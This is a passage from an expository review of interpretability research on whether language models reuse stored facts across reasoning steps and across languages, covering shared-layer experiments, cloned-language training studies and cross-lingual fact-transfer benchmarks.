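The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the mix of questions clearly matters. Johnston and colleagues infer that a model with about 890,000 parameters memorised when there were 4 relations but combined facts when there were 17. This agrees with the shortage claim, because with 17 relations the model has more to store, and memorising takes 8.5 times as much space as keeping two copies of each fact, compared with twice as much for 4. But with 17 relations each two-hop question also appears only about 0.6 times as often as each single-fact question, which favours learning the single facts early. The experiment can't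 separate these effects. It does show that a shortage of space is not enough to make a model generalise, even when a solution that needs less space is available.

### Running the same layers twice

If the duplicates come from the fixed order of layers, a model that reuses its layers should need only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers the same parameters as the first four. The model then learned to answer questions built from isolated facts, though much later than questions built from ordinary facts.

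Sharing layers also roughly halves the number of parameters, so this result alone doesn't show whether the sharing or the shortage is responsible. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated layers on a similar dataset. A model that ran four layers once failed completely on isolated facts. When the model ran the same four layers twice, it succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the data, and with four runs it needed about 2,000. Four layers have the same number of parameters however often the model runs them, so a smaller parameter count can't explain the improvement. An ordinary model with eight separate layers also failed, although it does as much computation as four layers run twice.

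*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in more detail, using four kinds of new question. The questions had two ordinary facts, an isolated fact only at the first step, an isolated fact only at the second, or isolated facts at both. A standard eight-layer model correctly answered all the questions with two ordinary facts and over 80% of those with an isolated fact only at the first step. It almost never succeeded when the fact at the second step was isolated, even after 3.5 million training steps.

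When the model trains on a single fact such as "Beth's boss is Carl", the lower layers retrieve Carl before the upper layers begin, so the upper layers only learn to pass Carl on to the output. They aren't trained to retrieve Carl from Beth. Zhang and colleagues checked this by blocking the flow of information between words in the top three layers. This had little effect on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero.

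With shared layers, accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and to 84% when both facts were. On natural-language questions built from a database of real facts, accuracy was 79% and 66% in the same two cases.

Sharing parameters also changed how the model represented the intermediate entity. Zhang and colleagues compared the activity for Beth as the result of a first step with the activity for Beth as an ordinary input. On a scale where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, the similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the shared one. The same parameters have to process both in the shared model, so training pushes it to give them a common format.

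### The same effect without shared parameters

A common format might be what matters, and a model could have one without sharing parameters. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to do this.

In one experiment, researchers gave the upper layers of a trained standard model extra training on isolated facts, presented in the model's internal format instead of as words. This substantially improved its answers to questions with an isolated second fact, without any extra two-hop examples.

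The other two methods fed the initial representations of words directly into the upper half of the network. The first added this to standard training. The second trained the two halves separately on single facts and used the whole network only for two-hop questions.

| Training method | Only first fact isolated | Only second fact isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | over 80% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
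| Shared layers | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Standard, plus single facts fed to the upper half | about 6% | nearly 100% | about 4% |
| Halves trained separately on single facts | 25% | high | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues' appendix gives lower figures for the shared model, about 80% when only the first fact is isolated and 60% when both are, but these are still far above those for the alternatives.

All three alternatives improve generalisation by teaching the upper layers facts that the lower layers already hold. Since this adds the missing second copy, economy itself can't be the source of the improvement. But a second copy isn't enough. The methods in the last two rows do well when only the second fact is isolated and poorly when the first one is, apparently because the lower half's output for an isolated fact doesn't match the input the upper half needs.

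Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found the same limit in a much larger model. They trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, forcing the facts for the first step into its early layers and those for the second step into later ones. The model still performed at about chance on new two-hop questions, so having the facts in the right order was not enough. But models could often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they could say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Perhaps they had already learned in their original training to use Python both as an answer and as a starting point.

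Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, encouraged a common format by changing only the data. They added examples in which the model sees an intermediate entity, such as Beth, and has to repeat it. With one relation at the first step, ordinary transformers then answered nearly all the two-hop questions, although they had trained on none. When Lin and colleagues kept only some of the added examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a simplified model, because without them the representations of Ann and Beth stay nearly unrelated.

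In this way the model learns something closer to a shortcut than to two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that adds up a row of scores for each word in the question. Training on "Beth, boss" raises Carl's score in Beth's row. Training also tends to produce simple score tables, in which related rows resemble each other. The examples of repetition link Ann's row to Beth's, so Carl's score rises in Ann's row too. The model can then get from Ann to Carl without looking up Beth. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations at the first step rose to nine, both in this model and in full transformers. Stronger weight decay, or smaller weights at the start of training, restored much of the lost accuracy and brought the representation of "Ann's mother" closer to that of Beth.

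Training is biased towards solutions with small, shared structure over ones with unrelated parts, which is a kind of economy. But this bias comes from how training adjusts the weights, and it exists whether or not the model is short of parameters.

Another method makes layers more alike without making them share parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) reports that on several artificial reasoning problems, a few layers run repeatedly do nearly as well as a model with the same total depth and separate parameters for each layer. Kohli and colleagues note that models with repeated layers are worse at memorising. Saunshi and colleagues therefore also trained models with a penalty on differences between the parameters of certain layers, and this gave a better balance between reasoning and recall.

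### Does a shortage of space lead to reuse?

Some results fit the shortage claim. In most of Johnston and colleagues' experiments with 17 relations, the gap between performance on training questions and on new ones widened as models grew, which may mean that models with more room memorise more answers. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models on networks of facts and tested them on missing facts that followed from the others, such as who someone's grandfather is. With long training, the largest models did worse than medium-sized ones. But larger models could match the best result if training stopped in time, so spare capacity made overfitting easier without ruling out generalisation. Models below a certain size could not reach that result at all, and the best models were large, with about one parameter for every 0.008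 bits of the researchers' measure of reasoning difficulty.

Sharing layers doesn't remove the need for size either. Zhang and colleagues trained shared models with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers. The deeper ones generalised better and faster, while the 4-layer model was unstable and answered only about 10% of questions with two isolated facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity, though it also had fewer layers at each step.

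Large language models are under much more capacity pressure than any of these small networks, and they still have trouble using a stored fact at either step. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that feeding a model's activity from a later layer, after it has found the intermediate entity, back into an earlier layer often corrected a wrong answer. The model therefore had the second fact but found the intermediate entity only after passing the layers that held that fact. *Back Attention* (2025) similarly describes failures in which information about the intermediate entity arrives at layer 28. The model stores the relevant facts across layers 20 to 31, so only the last four can still contribute.

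Allen-Zhu reported in a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) that most models in a series of training runs on general text were close to random guessing on two-hop questions about birth years when they had to answer immediately. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, and mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were present. Even at one bit per token, that training text would contain about 35 times as much information as a model of that size can store. If a shortage of parameters were enough to make models store facts in a reusable form, smaller models trained on the same text should have done so first.

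## Do languages share circuits inside large models?

Two-hop questions test whether a model can use one stored fact at different steps. Comparing languages tests reuse on a much larger scale, because a multilingual model's training text contains the same concepts, grammar and facts in many forms. Researchers have found that these models share concepts and grammar extensively across languages, but share facts much less.

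### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Batson's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". The three traces had nearly the same structure. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and together they led to features for largeness. Other features detected the language from cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text, and determined whether the word for "large" came out in English, French or Chinese.

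The circuit therefore has three parts: an operation (finding the opposite), a concept to apply it to (small) and an output language. The team changed each part separately in the original model:

- When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
- When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the question.
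- When they replaced the features that register the language, it gave the original answer in the new language.

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they also worked in the French and Chinese sentences. If the model had a separate circuit for opposites in each language, features taken from an English prompt should have had little effect in French or Chinese.

However, the team used unnaturally strong interventions, setting the synonym features to six times their activity in the prompt they came from. The answer changed at about four times that activity in all three languages, which at least suggests that the languages use these features in a similar way.

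The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in groups the team labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified traces. The step from "small" to "large" depends partly on the antonym features changing which tokens attention heads attend to, which the tracing method can't show. The team also chose their published examples from the traces that worked.

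### Counting shared features

To find out whether sharing extends beyond a few short sentences, Batson's team took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they listed the features that became active anywhere in the two versions and calculated

overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version.

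For example, if each version activates 1,000 features and 400 are common to both, 1,600 different features are active in total and the overlap is 25%.

Some features are active in almost any text, so even unrelated paragraphs will overlap somewhat. The team therefore also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only overlap above this baseline is evidence that the model represents the shared meaning the same way in both languages.

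Overlap was low in the first and last layers and much higher in the middle. We would expect this if the early layers assemble words from the tokens of a particular language, the middle layers do much of the work on meaning, and the last layers choose tokens in that language.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. If size is the reason, this is the opposite of what the shortage claim predicts. But a comparison of two models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences in training. Each model also has its own dictionary of features, and a dictionary that divides concepts more finely could give a different overlap for the same underlying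 activity.

The measure doesn't show what the shared features do. A feature for medicine could be active in both versions of a paragraph about a hospital even if the model used separate circuits to continue them. The replacement experiments are better evidence on whether the circuits are shared, although they cover far fewer texts.

### English as the default

Claude 3.5 Haiku favours English even though it shares features across languages. Its features for largeness often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. To produce the words in other languages, the model relies more on additional features that combine a word with a language. The features that detect an English quotation mark work mainly by suppressing other features that would otherwise suppress "large" in English and promote its equivalents in other languages. Batson's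 team conclude that the middle layers are multilingual but that English is the default output.

A similar pattern appears in several open models. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models convert different kinds of input into one shared space, process them there, and convert the result back. The name comes from a neuroscience theory about a brain region that combines information from different senses.

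The study first compared each model's internal activity at the end of an English sentence with its activity at the end of the Chinese equivalent, using 5,260 pairs by professional translators. In all four model families, translations produced more similar activity than unrelated sentences did, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. One of these models, BLOOM, has no dominant language in its training text, so sharing does not depend on having one.

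To see whether the shared space was closer to one language, they converted the activity after each layer directly into a prediction, as Du and colleagues did for memorised additions. They gave Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages. The early layers did not favour either language. From about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the network, the activity was closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, English text passed through a stage closer to Chinese. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language.

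The bias towards English therefore seems to come from the mix of training text. This bias doesn't mean these models translate whole sentences into English and back. The conversion finds the output words closest to the model's internal activity, and a shared concept of "write" could be closest to the English word because the model has produced that word most often.

Wu and colleagues found the same effect beyond human languages. At a comma in a list of Python values, activity in the middle layers of Llama 2 was close to the model's representation of the English word "and", which a person might say at that point when reading the list aloud. Sums written in digits, such as "5+3", produced activity similar to that for "five plus three".

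They also tested whether the shared space affects the output. While Llama 3 continued Spanish or Chinese texts, they took the difference between its internal activity for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's activity. This shifted the sentiment of the continuation about as effectively as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words. In another test, the model was about to complete "4=1+" with 3. Shifting its activity from the English "three" towards "two" often made it write "4=1+2+1", with the extra 1 keeping the sum correct. At the best setting, the model made this kind of correction in more than 90% of the sums.

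*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* mainly compares finished models from different developers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) is a more controlled study, because its researchers trained a series of models on different mixtures of languages and examined them with the kind of tracing that Anthropic uses. They found nearly identical representations across languages, with specific languages emerging in the later layers. This later stage depended partly on a small set of frequently active features that identify the language.

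### Grammar in 23 languages

Languages also share much of their grammar, although they express it very differently. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent concepts such as number, gender and tense across 23 languages. They studied the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya 23, which was designed for all 23 languages.

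For each concept in each language, researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from the activity in the model's middle layer. They then found the 32 features with the most influence on each classifier and compared these sets between languages. For some concepts, the overlap reached 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the studied languages with grammatical gender.

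The classifiers relied heavily on these shared features. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, average accuracy for Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so this fairly small group accounted for most of the drop.

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the activity of single features in Llama 3 while it translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature often turned a past-tense translation into the present tense, or a singular into a plural, usually without affecting the other grammatical concepts. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough, and extreme settings sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that were important to a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote.

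The amount of sharing may be somewhat overstated because Brinkmann and colleagues built their dictionary of features from mostly English text. A feature that responds only to Turkish grammar, for example, might have been too rare to get an entry. They checked that the dictionary could reconstruct activity from other languages well, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

Llama 3 shared about as much across languages as Aya 23, despite learning mainly from one language. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that shared grammar takes fewer parameters than a separate copy for each language, but they did not vary the number of parameters. They suggest another explanation, that a model that learns one language thoroughly may form abstractions it can extend to others, whereas a balanced mix could lead it to form separate abstractions first and perhaps never merge them. If so,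 the order in which a model learns could matter as much as how many parameters it has.

### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

Number, tense and the concept of smallness occur constantly in every language, so a model has many opportunities to connect the forms they take in different languages. Facts about particular people and places are spread much less evenly. Many people in Germany know that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, for example, but people rarely mention this in other languages.

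In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built a test from facts of this kind. They compared Wikipedia in 12 languages and selected articles that existed in only one of them. From these they produced 384 questions and translated each into the other 11 languages, and people checked the questions and translations. If a model was trained on text about Meister only in German and can answer the question in Korean, it must have transferred the fact between languages.

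The test has two scores:

overall = questions answered correctly in both languages ÷ all questions

transfer = questions answered correctly in both languages ÷ questions answered correctly in the original language.

| Model | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

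Dividing Gemini's overall score by its transfer score shows that it could answer about 64% of the questions in the original language. It had stored those facts but failed to carry about a third of them over to other languages.

The test assumes that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a subject, the model's training data contained little about it in that language. Some of the facts probably appear elsewhere on the web, where a model could learn them without transfer, so the true transfer rate could be lower. Goldman and colleagues also ran a version with more popular articles, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was similar, at 67.8%.

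Transfer was much better between languages with the same script. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test, but it uses the Latin alphabet, and facts transferred between it and those languages about as well as they did among the European languages. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the score was 100% from German to Indonesian and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. These extremes come from only 16 German and 28 Portuguese questions, but the pattern also holds across the other pairs.

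The effect of size differed from that in Anthropic's comparison. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, from half a billion to over 70 billion parameters. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion, but a further fivefold increase added only about 7 percentage points. The overall score kept rising, mainly because the larger models knew more facts in the original language.

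### The same answer from separate copies

A model that answers a question correctly in two languages may have learned the answer separately in each. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by changing a fact in one language and checking whether it also changed in others. If a model uses one stored fact for both English and Hebrew, then editing the model to give the wrong birthplace for Alan Turing in English should make it give the same wrong birthplace in Hebrew.

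They assembled about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, and used models with 7 billion parameters. In each language, they selected 500 facts that a model knew and edited its weights to replace each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. Their main editing method changes several feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, where earlier research had found that much of factual recall takes place.

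Ifergan and colleagues report that the four models they tested could recall a fact in 1.9 to 2.8 languages on average, but an edit to a fact took effect in only 1.5 to 2.0. The second count includes the edited language, so an edit reached at most one other language on average. The gap was larger between languages with different scripts. In BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models, a fact recalled in one language had an average 36% chance of being recalled in another with a different script, while an edit had an 8.4% chance of carrying over.

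Some groups of languages showed opposite patterns on the two measures. Models' answers in Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian agreed more often with their answers in the Latin-script languages than with each other. But edits spread more readily among these three Cyrillic-script languages than between them and the Latin-script ones. Agreement between Russian and English must therefore depend partly on separate copies, or at least on routes that the edits did not affect.

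That second possibility limits the conclusion, because an edit could add a new association to the English form of a name without removing the original fact. The model would then still retrieve that fact through Hebrew. Three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87, but two of them are based on the same account of where models store facts. The test also used older and fairly small models, some of which were trained mainly on English.

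Even so, duplicate facts are a problem for the shortage claim, as the reversal curse was. Storing facts separately for each language also leaves many of them available in only one. On average, the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language but only 27.6% in their best language.

### How can a model share concepts but not facts?

The tests measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose three models can process both French and Japanese. The first stores concepts and facts separately for each language, the second shares concepts across them but stores facts separately, and the third shares both.

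| What the model shares | Feature overlap | Facts learned in both languages | Facts learned in one language | Effect of editing a fact in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | Correct in both | Correct only in that language | French only |
| Concepts | High | Correct in both | Correct only in that language | French only |
| Concepts and facts | High | Correct in both | Correct in both | Both languages |

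Measuring feature overlap cannot distinguish a model that shares only concepts from one that also shares facts, and asking about widely known facts cannot distinguish any of the three. Only ECLeKTic and the editing experiments test whether a model can recall in one language a fact it learned in another. Real models seem to fall between the last two rows, and closer to the last for languages that share a script.

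The importance of script suggests that much of the difficulty lies in recognising names. In the example of the 10,000 towns, even a model with one shared table had to record which town each unrelated foreign name referred to. Shared features for "city" or "is located in" don't supply that information. "Tobias Meister" is spelled the same in German and Indonesian, so the model doesn't need to match two spellings. In Japanese, it has to connect different characters to the same person, and it may have seen that spelling rarely or never.

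The order of processing could add to the problem. In the three-step account of recall, a model starts adding facts to a subject's name in its early layers, where Batson's team found the least overlap between languages. If the model attaches a fact to the German form of a name at that stage, it may be unable to recall the fact from the Japanese form, even if both forms later activate some of the same features. This is an inference from two sets of experiments, neither of which tested it directly.

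Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help with the ECLeKTic questions. Its overall score was 34.5% without help and 35.3% when the prompt suggested using knowledge from other languages. Naming the original language raised the score to 41.4%, and adding the title of the original article raised it to 47.4%. Including the relevant passage, still in the original language, raised it to 94.3%. The model could evidently read a fact in one language and answer in another, so its main difficulty was finding the fact in its own parameters. The reversal curse involves the same difference between using facts in the prompt and recalling stored ones.

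More recent models also store facts that they cannot readily recall in another language. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast, on ECLeKTic. They counted correct answers in languages other than the original, whether or not the model could also answer in the original. They asked the questions both directly and with instructions to reason in a particular language first.

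| How the model answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Directly, in the language of the question | about 38% |
| After reasoning in the language of the question | about 44% |
| After reasoning in English | about 47% |
| After reasoning in the fact's original language | 51.0% |
| After working out where the fact came from and choosing a language | 53.1% |

Changing the language helped more than reasoning in the language of the question, which suggests that the models had already stored many of the facts they seemed to lack. English worked less well than the fact's own language, so switching to English does not reliably retrieve what a model has stored, despite the special position of English inside many models. When Diskind and colleagues had the models try each of a set of languages separately, at least one attempt was correct for more than 80% of the questions, although some of those answers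 may have been lucky.

The problem also affects facts that a model could have learned in the language of the question. A separate test used Ifergan and colleagues' facts, which Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. When the models answered directly, they got 66.5% of the English questions right but only 39.3% of the Japanese ones. When they could choose a language to reason in, the Japanese score rose to 66.8%.

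Reasoning before answering does not remove the barrier completely. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports that models trained to reason first still have difficulty transferring knowledge between scripts. The barrier also affects questions that need several facts. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues describe models that can answer such a question in English but not in another language.

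ECLeKTic relies on Wikipedia to estimate what a model has read. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) instead controlled the text, by continuing to train a model on data with all Persian mentions of certain entities removed. Any knowledge of those entities in Persian therefore had to come from English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, compared with an estimated accuracy of 26.0% without any transfer. Some of the facts had transferred from English to Persian, but most had not.

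## Does a shortage of parameters make languages share?

To test whether a shortage of parameters makes languages share, researchers have trained their own models on languages that are identical except for their tokens. The effect of size is hard to isolate with existing models and real languages, because the models also differ in training text and methods, and the languages differ in script, grammar and subject matter.

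### Cloning a language

A model receives text as a series of token numbers. Suppose a vocabulary has 2,048 tokens and "honey" is number 500. An experimenter can clone English by doubling the vocabulary and adding 2,048 to every token number in some of the text, so that "honey" becomes number 2,548 there. The model starts with unrelated random embeddings for tokens 500 and 2,548, and nothing in the input marks them as the same word. The two languages still have the same grammar, meanings and statistics.

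A model that learned the correspondence could use one set of circuits for both languages and would need little more than a second set of embeddings, whereas without it the model would have to learn English twice. Sharing therefore saves as much space as possible, but the training text has none of the clues found in real languages, such as names and numerals with the same spelling.

### A small model that shared more than a large one

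After training on Wikipedia in 104 languages, BERT, an early Google model that learns by filling in hidden words, represented sentences with the same meaning in different languages similarly, although nothing in its training indicated which sentences matched. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) hypothesised that this happened because BERT had a limited number of parameters.

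They trained a small BERT with about 1 million parameters and a large one with 88 million on an easy-to-read New Testament, in English and cloned English. To measure sharing, they gave each model a word and checked whether its copy produced the most similar activity of all the words in the other language. They repeated this with whole sentences, averaging the activity over the tokens. They ran both tests on the input representations and on the activity after the eighth layer. The multilinguality score is the average of the four results, so a score of 1 means every match was correct.

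BERT also adds a list of numbers, called a position embedding, to each token to mark its place in the sentence. These embeddings are normally the same for every language, which gives the model a common reference point. In some runs, Dufter and Schütze gave the clone its own position embeddings.

| Test | Small model | Large model | Small, separate positions | Large, separate positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
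| Matching words, input | .88 | .63 | .40 | .01 |
| Matching sentences, input | .16 | .27 | .33 | .01 |
| Matching words, layer 8 | .79 | .47 | .09 | .00 |
| Matching sentences, layer 8 | .97 | .97 | .39 | .01 |
| Multilinguality score | .70 | .58 | .30 | .01 |

The larger model shared less, as the shortage claim predicts, and a rough count of bits suggests that only the small model was short of space. The corpus has 228,000 words. If each word were one token and all 2,048 tokens were equally likely, one copy would take about 2.5 million bits and two copies about 5 million, which is probably an overestimate. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the small model could hold 2 to 3.6 million bits and the large one could hold at least 176 million. These rates come from models that predict the next token, so they may not apply exactly to BERT.

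But a shortage of parameters was not enough to make the languages share. When Dufter and Schütze reversed the word order in the cloned sentences, the small model's score fell from .70 to .01, although the model was no larger and the reversed text was just as regular. The score also fell to .25 when they gave each language a different half of the New Testament, so the original score depended heavily on the two languages containing the same sentences.

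Sharing appeared late in training, when predictions on the training text were improving only slowly. In the small model, it rose while predictions on new text were still improving, but in the large model, most of the rise came after those predictions had started to get worse. Dufter and Schütze suggest that a model begins to share when it has to use its parameters efficiently. But the large model could have stored both copies many times over, and it still reached .58 with shared positions, so something other than a lack of space must have contributed.

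The comparison between sizes also has weak points. The small model's learning rate was 20 times higher than the large one's, so size was not the only difference. With shared positions, the large model matched sentences as well as the small one at layer 8 and better at the input, so its lower score comes entirely from matching single words out of context. The results with separate positions are more convincing because the large model did worse on all four tests. But the corpus was tiny, and there were only two sizes. Dufter and Schütze used only the large design for English, German and Hindi because the small one performed poorly, so they did not test the effect of size on real languages.

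### Up to eight copies of English

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on up to eight clones of English web text. The text totalled about 131 billion tokens, divided equally among the clones. Even if each token carried only one bit of information, that would be more than 25 times what the largest model could store. Every model was therefore far short of capacity, and merging the clones would have partly eased the shortage.

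Instead, models with more clones learned more slowly. A model with 42 million parameters and eight clones needed 5.0 times as many training steps to reach a certain loss as the same model with one language. The final loss also increased with the number of clones at all six model sizes, although Howe and Wingate trained fewer models at the largest size. Models with more clones had more parameters in total because each clone has its own embeddings, but the attention and feed-forward blocks, which the clones could have shared, stayed the same size.

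The model shared some learning between the clones. Each of the eight supplied an eighth of the text, so learning each in isolation should have taken about eight times as long, but it took five times as long. However, the slowdown grew as training went on.

To check that the clones were competing for space, Howe and Wingate replaced the second of two clones with other material. The model learned English as efficiently alongside random tokens as a model trained on English alone, but less efficiently alongside Russian or a second copy of English. The competition was therefore between bodies of text that contain something to learn, and a second copy of English had much the same effect as a foreign language.

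### A solution that training does not find

Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that the design allowed clones to share, so it doesn't explain why these models kept them apart. They first gave every copy of a token the same random starting embedding, so "honey" began with identical numbers in every clone, though training could then change each copy independently. The models with these embeddings learned as efficiently as a model with one language.

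They also took a model already trained on one language, duplicated its embeddings and output weights to create two, four or eight clones of that language, and trained it on all of them. After extra training equal to 2% of the original run, the model had returned to its original loss on every clone.

A solution shared between languages therefore exists, fits in the same attention and feed-forward blocks, and gives better predictions. Ordinary training can keep a model at this solution but does not reach it from a random start, just as it does not reach the compact solution for parity. A shortage of parameters makes the shared solution more valuable, but does not give training a way to reach it.

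*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) defines perfect multilinguality for a space of representations and proves that the space's capacity needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In the models tested, quality still declined as languages were added, by an amount that depended on data and computation.

### Helping the model to connect the clones

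Howe and Wingate next tried to show the models which tokens matched. They replaced part of the training text with passages that appeared twice, once in each of two clones, so that the models could practise translating. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, whatever the number of clones. But with most numbers of clones, adding these passages barely changed the final loss or made it slightly worse. The models could match tokens across clones when translating, but did not use this ability to combine what they had learned from each clone.

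The exception was eight clones, where enough paired text suddenly reduced the loss. At about 1 billion parameters, this happened when between a quarter and a half of the training text was paired. The gap to the single-language model then fell from about 0.35–0.44 nats to 0.19–0.24 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With two clones, more paired text widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.24.

Weight decay made almost no difference on its own. But with 75% paired text, strong weight decay produced the same sudden improvement with six clones as well as eight, though not with five. Weight decay can evidently favour a shared solution once the training text connects the clones, much as it favours the general circuit in grokking.

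The most effective method added a second training objective. It rewarded the model when its middle-layer activity for a passage in one clone was more similar to its activity for the same passage in another clone than to its activity for 31 other passages. With six or eight clones, this closed about 83–84% of the gap to the single-language model. With four it closed 26%, and with two it did not help. But when Howe and Wingate compared 512 passages at a time instead of 32, the method closed roughly 43% of the gap even with two clones.

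Howe and Wingate have no explanation for why these methods work better with more clones. A shortage of parameters is one possible explanation, since eight separate copies waste more parameters than two. But each clone also has less text when there are more of them, so a model gains more by learning from the others, even if it has more parameters than it needs.

Results from models of different sizes give some reason to doubt that a shortage of parameters makes languages share. With eight clones, paired text began to help at a similar share of the training text in models with 14.7 million and about 1 billion parameters. If a shortage of parameters set this threshold, the larger model should have needed more clones or more pairs. However, Howe and Wingate tested only two and eight clones at the larger size, so they could have missed a shift between those numbers.

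### The same amount of text, in a different mixture

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, found that the proportions of the clones strongly affect sharing. They trained models with about 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. Their main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also calculated token efficiency:

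tokens a single-language model needs for the same perplexity ÷ tokens the multilingual model saw in that language.

A value above 1 means that text in the other clones helped.

| Mixture | Perplexity in the clone | Perplexity of a model trained on that clone's text alone | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clones, 50% each | 26.1 | 25.3 | 0.89 |
| Two clones, result for the one with 10% | 32.8 | 48.4 | 2.08 |
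| Ten clones, 10% each | about 35.6 | 48.4 | about 1.7 |

When the two clones were equally common, they slightly hindered each other. In the uneven mixture, the rarer clone benefited considerably from the common one, and the model's internal activity suggests that it reused circuits. Schäfer and colleagues compared the weight changes that training would make for the same passage in each clone. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the similarity was 0.07 in the balanced model and 0.53 in the uneven one.

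The result for ten equal clones appears to support the shortage claim. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may have pushed the model to share, but they did not test this by varying the model's size with ten clones. The model also has more to gain from sharing when each clone has only 120 million tokens rather than 600 million, which could produce the same result.

This finding is compatible with Howe and Wingate's. Schäfer and colleagues compare each clone with a model trained on that clone's text alone, whereas Howe and Wingate compare it with a model that had all the text in one language. A model with eight clones that takes 5.0 times as long as the single-language model needs five-eighths as much text per clone, which is a token efficiency of 1.6. Both studies therefore found partial sharing with many clones, but much less than a fully shared solution would give.

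Schäfer and colleagues also changed the order of the text while keeping the overall split even. One clone made up 90% of the text in the first half of training, and the other made up 90% in the second half. With 2.4 billion tokens, the perplexities on the two clones were 22.8 and 20.4, compared with 23.3 on both under a constant even mixture. The models had the same number of parameters and were trained on the same amount of text in each clone, so a difference in how short of parameters they were cannot explain the improvement. A model may first build circuits for the dominant clone, after which connecting the other clone to those circuits is easier than building a second set.

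The evidence from English and French was inconclusive. When only 10% of the text was French, the model learned French more efficiently than a French-only model, with a token efficiency of 1.27 if the languages shared the tokens they had in common. But this advantage disappeared with longer training, the model's representations of the two languages were no more alike than those of a model trained on a balanced mixture, and switching the dominant language halfway through training did not help both languages.

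### When facts transfer between languages

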